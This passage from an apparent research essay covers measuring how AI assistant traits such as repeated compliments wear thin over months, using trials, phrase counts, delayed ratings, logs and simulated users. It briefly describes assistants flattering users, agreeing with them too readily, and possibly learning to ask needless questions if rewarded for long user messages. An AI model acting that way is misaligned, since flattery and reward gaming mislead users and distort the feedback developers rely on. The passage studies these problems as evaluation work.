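| 1 | One group gets compliments in every reply and another in a quarter of replies; three groups get the plain version | Measures the first-meeting effect at two strengths |
| 9 | One plain group starts getting compliments in every reply | Compares newcomers with people who have had two months of compliments |
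| 21–22 | Another plain group starts getting compliments in every reply | Main comparison, with people who have had five months of compliments |
| 24 | Everyone chooses between versions again and answers the questions about motive | Shows whether preferences and suspicion have changed |
| 25–26 | Half of the group with five months of compliments switches to the plain version | Separates tiring of compliments from tiring of the assistant |
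| 27–30 | Payments stop, and people may keep whichever version they like | Measures wanting without payment |
| 30 | Researchers repeat the dependence questions and explain the study | Checks for lasting effects |

Researchers should write down in advance what would count against the trait. The compliment has worn thin if, in weeks 21 and 22, people who have had it since the start rate the assistant at least five points lower than people who have just begun to get it, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely below zero. If the experienced group also rates the assistant no higher than the group that never had compliments, the assistant would do as well without compliments. A shift towards the plain version in the second choice would strengthen the case against them.

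If people who get compliments in every reply have tired of them, but people who get them in a quarter of replies still prefer the assistant to the plain one, the developer should make compliments rarer. The developer should remove a trait if liking falls while wanting and dependence rise, even if the trait keeps customers.

The compliment should pass only if the whole confidence interval excludes a fall of five points or more. Finding no significant fall isn't enough for a trait to pass. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* detected no change in the gap between its corrective AI and a textbook explanation, yet it couldn't rule out a change of five points. With 300 people in each group, a measured fall of one point would have an interval from a fall of 4.4 points to a rise of 2.4, so the compliment could stay.

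## Cheaper tests and how far they can stand in

No developer can run a six-month trial on every trait of every new model. Four cheaper methods could replace part of that testing, though each leaves out something the trial would have measured.

| Substitute | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated counts | Thousands of replies to varied prompts | How often a user would see each phrase, opening or joke | Whether anyone minds |
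| Delayed ratings | A second rating of the same reply, some days later | How opinions change once people have used the reply | The effect of repetition |
| Conversation logs | Months of users' messages | Changes in what people type and correct | Their reasons |
| Simulated users | A language model with an invented person's profile and history | Messages and ratings for any number of sessions | Possibly boredom and irritation |

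### Counting what a user would see

For *Antislop* (2025), Paech, Roush and colleagues had several models write 2,000 pieces of fiction each. Software then divided the frequency of each word and short phrase in a model's text by its frequency in human writing. In stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B, "voice trembling slightly" was 731 times as common as in the human text. Even in the models that overused it, "It's not X, it's Y" was only 6.3 times as common. Habits differed between families of models, so developers need a separate count for each model.

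A phrase can have a high ratio of model use to human use and still be rare. Suppose people write one phrase once in 100 million words and a model uses it 1,000 times as often, or once in 100,000 words. People write a second phrase once in 2,000 words, and the model uses it 6.3 times as often, or about once in 317. Someone who reads 600 replies of 200 words in a month would see the first phrase about once and the second nearly 380 times. A developer who fixed phrases in order of this ratio would start with the one users rarely see.

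Wu and colleagues propose two measures that are closer to a user's experience: the share of replies that contain a pattern, and the share in which human readers judge it unnecessary or out of place. Counting replies instead of occurrences also prevents one faulty text from distorting the result. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compares models' English and Czech with matching collections of human writing. One of the models' common four-word sequences in Czech was "proti proti proti proti" ("against against against against"), because Gemini 1.5 Pro had got stuck on the word in a single text.

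Wu and colleagues also recommend looking for patterns in one sample of replies and measuring them in another, because a search through a million phrases will always turn up some that are common in that sample only by chance. Measuring rare phrases also takes large samples. If 10 replies out of 2,000 contain a phrase, its true rate could plausibly be from 0.27% to 0.92%, so a user who reads 600 replies a month might see it twice or five times.

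Openings and jokes are harder to count than fixed phrases because their wording changes. Ruth reads "Smart to check before the rush" and "Smart to check before the weekend" as the same compliment, so the software should replace the details with a blank before counting. A joke can come back in entirely new words, so another model can group the versions, but a person should check some of its groups.

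A developer can estimate how often a particular user sees a pattern by multiplying the number of replies she reads on each subject by the pattern's rate in that subject, then adding the results. Suppose a consoling phrase appears in 12% of replies about personal troubles and 0.5% of replies about code. A programmer who reads 500 replies about code and 20 about personal troubles in a month would see it about five times. Someone going through a divorce who reads 150 replies about personal troubles that month would see it about 18 times.

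The sample should cover users' settings as well as the subjects they discuss. The personality setting that produced most of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins accounted for 2.5% of its replies, so a random sample of 2,000 replies would include only about 50 with that setting. OpenAI first counted the word because a researcher happened to notice it. Comparing every word's frequency in the old and new models wouldn't depend on someone noticing a particular word first.

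In the rating model, a count estimates *n*, the number of exposures, but not the slope *s*. Ruth may see "total flour" and "smart to check" equally often but find only one of them annoying.

The *Antislop* software could also help with the human trial, because it can remove the phrases it finds. One group of users could get the model with its habit and another the same model without it. When a banned phrase appears, the program goes back to the phrase's first word, makes that word less likely and has the model continue from there. This slows the model by 69% to 96%, but Paech and colleagues also trained a version of Gemma that used 83% to 92% fewer of the banned phrases, with almost no loss in writing quality.

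### Asking again two days later

People usually rate a reply before they have done anything with it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks for a rating after a conversation about a subject such as travel, shopping or homework. If the user later opens an email, such as a hotel booking, that shares enough words with the conversation, the extension shows the old reply and asks for a new rating.

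Eight people used it for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating.

| Rating (five-point scale) | Times it rose | Times it fell | Average change | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
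| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

Every average got worse, but only the change in trust was statistically significant, and it would not remain so after the usual correction for testing five ratings at once. The tests seem to have had little data. Clarity ratings fell 29 times and never rose, which would be very strong evidence if the falls were independent. But the *p* for clarity was 0.068, which is what the same test gives for just four falls and no rises, so the researchers probably compared one average per person, and only about four people's averages changed.

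Participants gave sensible reasons for changing their minds. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned it had been repealed. But nobody gave second ratings at randomly chosen times, without a related email, so the study can't separate the effect of using a reply from the effect of being asked again. At least one participant said the repeated surveys themselves had made her notice how often the model agreed with her.

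Delayed ratings should work well for detecting undeserved praise, since Ruth may not learn for days that a draft was bad. They work poorly for detecting tedium, because the first and delayed ratings concern the same reply and she may have seen few other compliments in between. To detect tedium, researchers would have to ask users about the assistant's manner and check whether their first ratings of new replies fall over the months.

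### What people type, and what they keep retyping

Companies already have months of conversation logs, which they can study without surveying users. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analysed 139,535 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sessions from 2023 and 2024, shared with consent by 7,955 people. It split each opening message into the request and the wording around it. In "Please write a Python program", for example, "please" is the wording and the rest is the request.

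People kept bringing new requests but soon settled on a few ways of asking. A regular user had made about four kinds of request by the fifth session and 14 by the twentieth, according to the researchers' fitted curves, while the number of wordings rose only from 2.2 to 3.5. Early habits also lasted. People who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later sessions, compared with 2.5% for everyone else.

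This makes the first few sessions a poor baseline for measuring wear, since people are still working out how to talk to the assistant. A change between the second month and the fourth would be more informative, if the model stayed the same. When 246 of the users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their wording became more varied again.

Zhu and colleagues also found that people whose early wording varied more kept using the site longer. People with more uses for a chatbot would probably do both, so a company can't assume that varied wording is a sign of satisfaction. The researchers say their data can't establish the cause.

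Message length is just as ambiguous, as the trial of PAIR suggested. In her first week, Ruth might write, "Good morning! Could you work out the flour for 80 sourdough loaves and 40 baguettes, please?" By the tenth week she types "80 sd 40 bag" and gets the same answer. She has learned to save time by typing less. But she may also have withdrawn, and stopped mentioning her ideas for new loaves because the assistant called every one of them wonderful, which would shorten her messages too. If the assistant has a memory, she may also have less to explain.

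Other behaviour can help distinguish skill from withdrawal. A skilled user will probably keep bringing new kinds of task and accept most answers, while someone who is withdrawing may bring fewer kinds and abandon more conversations. But Ruth could be both skilled and withdrawing. Randomly assigning which users get compliments would help more. If those who get them shorten their messages after the second month and the others carry on as before, skill is an unlikely explanation, because both groups have had the same time to learn.

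Corrections are easier to interpret than length. Wani (2026), in *RecalibrateGPT*, asked 12 people who had used language models at least five days a week for six months or more to describe their frustrations and the corrections they retyped most. Their 96 examples came from a survey rather than logs, so they show what people remember typing. Wani sorted the complaints into four kinds of fatigue:

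- retyping the same instructions
- scanning long answers for the line that matters
- struggling to choose among options
- pulling the conversation back to its subject

None of these complaints is mainly about personality, which suggests that extra work may often be what wears heavy users down. Scanning comes closest, because compliments and closing offers add text that users have to scan past. The study had 12 participants and one person sorted their answers, so it is better for suggesting what to look for than for showing how common each complaint is. The same participants later judged screens from Wani's own redesigned interface less tiring than ordinary chat, but they didn't use it in daily life.

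A developer could search the logs for repeated requests such as "shorter", "no emojis" or "skip the intro", and count them per hundred replies for each user. A rising rate would be fairly direct evidence that the user is tired of one of the assistant's habits. A falling rate could mean that the assistant has improved, or that the user has changed the settings or given up asking.

### Language models that play returning users

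A simulated user is a language model instructed to behave like a particular person, such as a baker who dislikes small talk. To simulate a returning user, researchers save information from each session and give it to the model at the next one. For shopping-style recommendations, *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives each simulated user a profile, a memory of recent choices and a full history. The model periodically reviews the history and updates the profile.

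Such programs can cover months cheaply. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) simulates sessions over weeks to months, during which a person might gradually lose interest in a favourite film director. The program makes these changes by following rules its designers wrote. If a designer makes a simulated Ruth one point less fond of compliments each week, the simulation will show wear because of that rule, which teaches us nothing about real people. *E2Sim* (2026) ran one simulation for 60 days and got more meaningful chains of events and fewer near-duplicate actions than four simpler methods. A believable life needs that kind of coherence, but it doesn't show that a simulated person gets bored when a real one would.

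There is little evidence on boredom in simulated users. In an experiment in *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated viewers scrolled through recommendations for only action and horror films. They came to rate those categories higher, particularly after 20 pages. The researchers think repeated exposure increased liking, but they didn't check whether real viewers would have tired of horror by then. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) mentions a system whose simulated users can report boredom, but it studies a related problem, in which a setting for how long simulated users browse also changes what they like. A simulated user told to get bored easily might therefore dislike the assistant from the first day.

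Simulated users are also too patient. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that they never expressed real frustration in customer-service tasks. Assistants succeeded with up to 77.8% of simulated customers but only 63.6% of human ones. *TRACER* (2026) reports that training simulated customers on real conversations made their writing more like people's, with more of the usual slips and untidiness, but this doesn't establish that they lose patience when a person would.

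*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customer messages with real ones, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in a conversation, one model read everything so far and wrote the customer's next message, and another model classified both that message and the real one. Customers who never bought showed resistance in 25.1% of their real messages but only 13.5% of the simulated ones. The real customers said they were busy and went quiet, while the simulated ones asked about the price.

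Telling the simulator that it could be bored, curt or impatient made it more resistant on average, but much of the extra resistance came in simulations of customers who had actually bought. A developer who used it to study how a personality wears thin could get a realistic number of irritated users and still misjudge who they were or what had irritated them. Chen studied single sales conversations, so no one has yet run this test over months of use.

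Simulated preferences may also change too little. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) measured how much people's interests changed over three months. The average drift score was 0.63 for real users and 0.17 for users in a widely used synthetic dataset, whose interests also changed more abruptly. However, interests differ from tastes in an assistant's manner. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people reread descriptions they had written two years earlier of how they wanted AI to behave. Although most now used AI far more often, 92% agreed that the description still fitted. A simulator would therefore also be wrong if it invented large changes in these preferences.

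*PRISM-X* also offers the closest comparison between people and simulated users. Each participant talked to four models and ranked them, and GPT-4o did the same while playing that participant. Across the whole group, the simulated and human rankings had a correlation of at least 0.98, though across only four models. For individuals the match was poor. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is an identical ranking, the simulated users scored 0.11 after holding their own conversations, compared with 0.57 for the agreement between people's own ratings and rankings.

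Friendlier replies raised the odds that a person would rank a model first, but not the odds that a simulated user would. A simulator that misses a trait's initial appeal will probably be poor at predicting how that appeal fades. The assistant's next reply also tended to be more flattering after flattery from a person, but less flattering after flattery from a simulated user. Over months, a simulated Ruth might not receive the same compliments as the real one. Kirk and colleagues note that they tested a simple method with GPT-4o and that newer simulators may do better.

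A more basic reason to doubt simulated users is that the model behind one normally stays the same between sessions, while a person who reads the same compliment for the sixtieth time has been changed by the first 59. Anything the simulated user carries over has to be in its context, the text it receives. Summarizing past sessions makes this worse, because a sensible summary of Ruth's mornings would keep the flour orders and drop the compliments. The designer could add a line saying that she has now seen the compliment 60 times, but the model would then be predicting how people talk about repetition.

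That prediction might still be accurate. Models were trained on many complaints about flattery, and a model doesn't need to feel irritation to predict it. But the accuracy is uncertain, which is a reason to test simulated users against people before relying on them.

### From cheap screening to a human trial

Mitchell and colleagues argue for combining trials, field data and simulation because each has different weaknesses. Trials can isolate a cause, but they are short, lose participants and may make people behave unnaturally. Field data show ordinary use on a large scale, but outside events can distort them and companies keep most of them private. Simulations can explore harmful situations without exposing anyone to them, but most cover only a few sessions, become unrealistic over longer periods and can't reveal risks that are absent from the model's training data. The argument is about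 dangers such as dependence, but it applies equally well to milder problems such as annoying compliments.

A developer could start by running automated counts on every candidate model. Running those counts on long histories from simulated users would show whether the assistant repeats itself more as its memory fills up. Because assistants treat simulated users differently from real ones, the developer should compare the results with a sample of real logs. After release to a small group, corrections and delayed ratings would show which common habits people object to. The full human trial could then focus on the few traits that users see often and that either draw complaints or matter greatly to the product.

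Before a cheap test replaces a trial, it has to predict how fast ratings change in trials with people. For counts of repeated phrases, this means using past trials to estimate how much liking falls per exposure, then predicting the fall for a new phrase. Corrections and delayed ratings need a similar conversion, whereas simulated users can give the ratings directly. As a first check against the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, a good substitute should predict that the friendly assistants' lead in engagingness shrinks by about 0.36 points a session and that their helpfulness ratings do not fall. Newer models may have been trained on the published results, however, so a fair test of simulated users needs unpublished trials.

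One trial is also too few, because a correlation between predicted and measured slopes must reach 0.88 with five traits, or 0.63 with ten, to be unlikely to arise by chance. The substitute should also predict better than a rule of thumb that needs no testing, such as Felmlee's suggestion that the most striking qualities are the first to become too much.

Mitchell and colleagues want long-term measures to guide training as well as evaluation. That would make a bad substitute more harmful. If training rewarded long messages from users as a sign of interest, the model could learn to ask needless questions.

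Even a validated screen needs occasional checking, because new models will have new habits. Developers should include a few randomly chosen traits that passed the screen in the human trial, along with the ones that failed. If they test only the failures, they will find the screen's false alarms but not the traits it wrongly let through.
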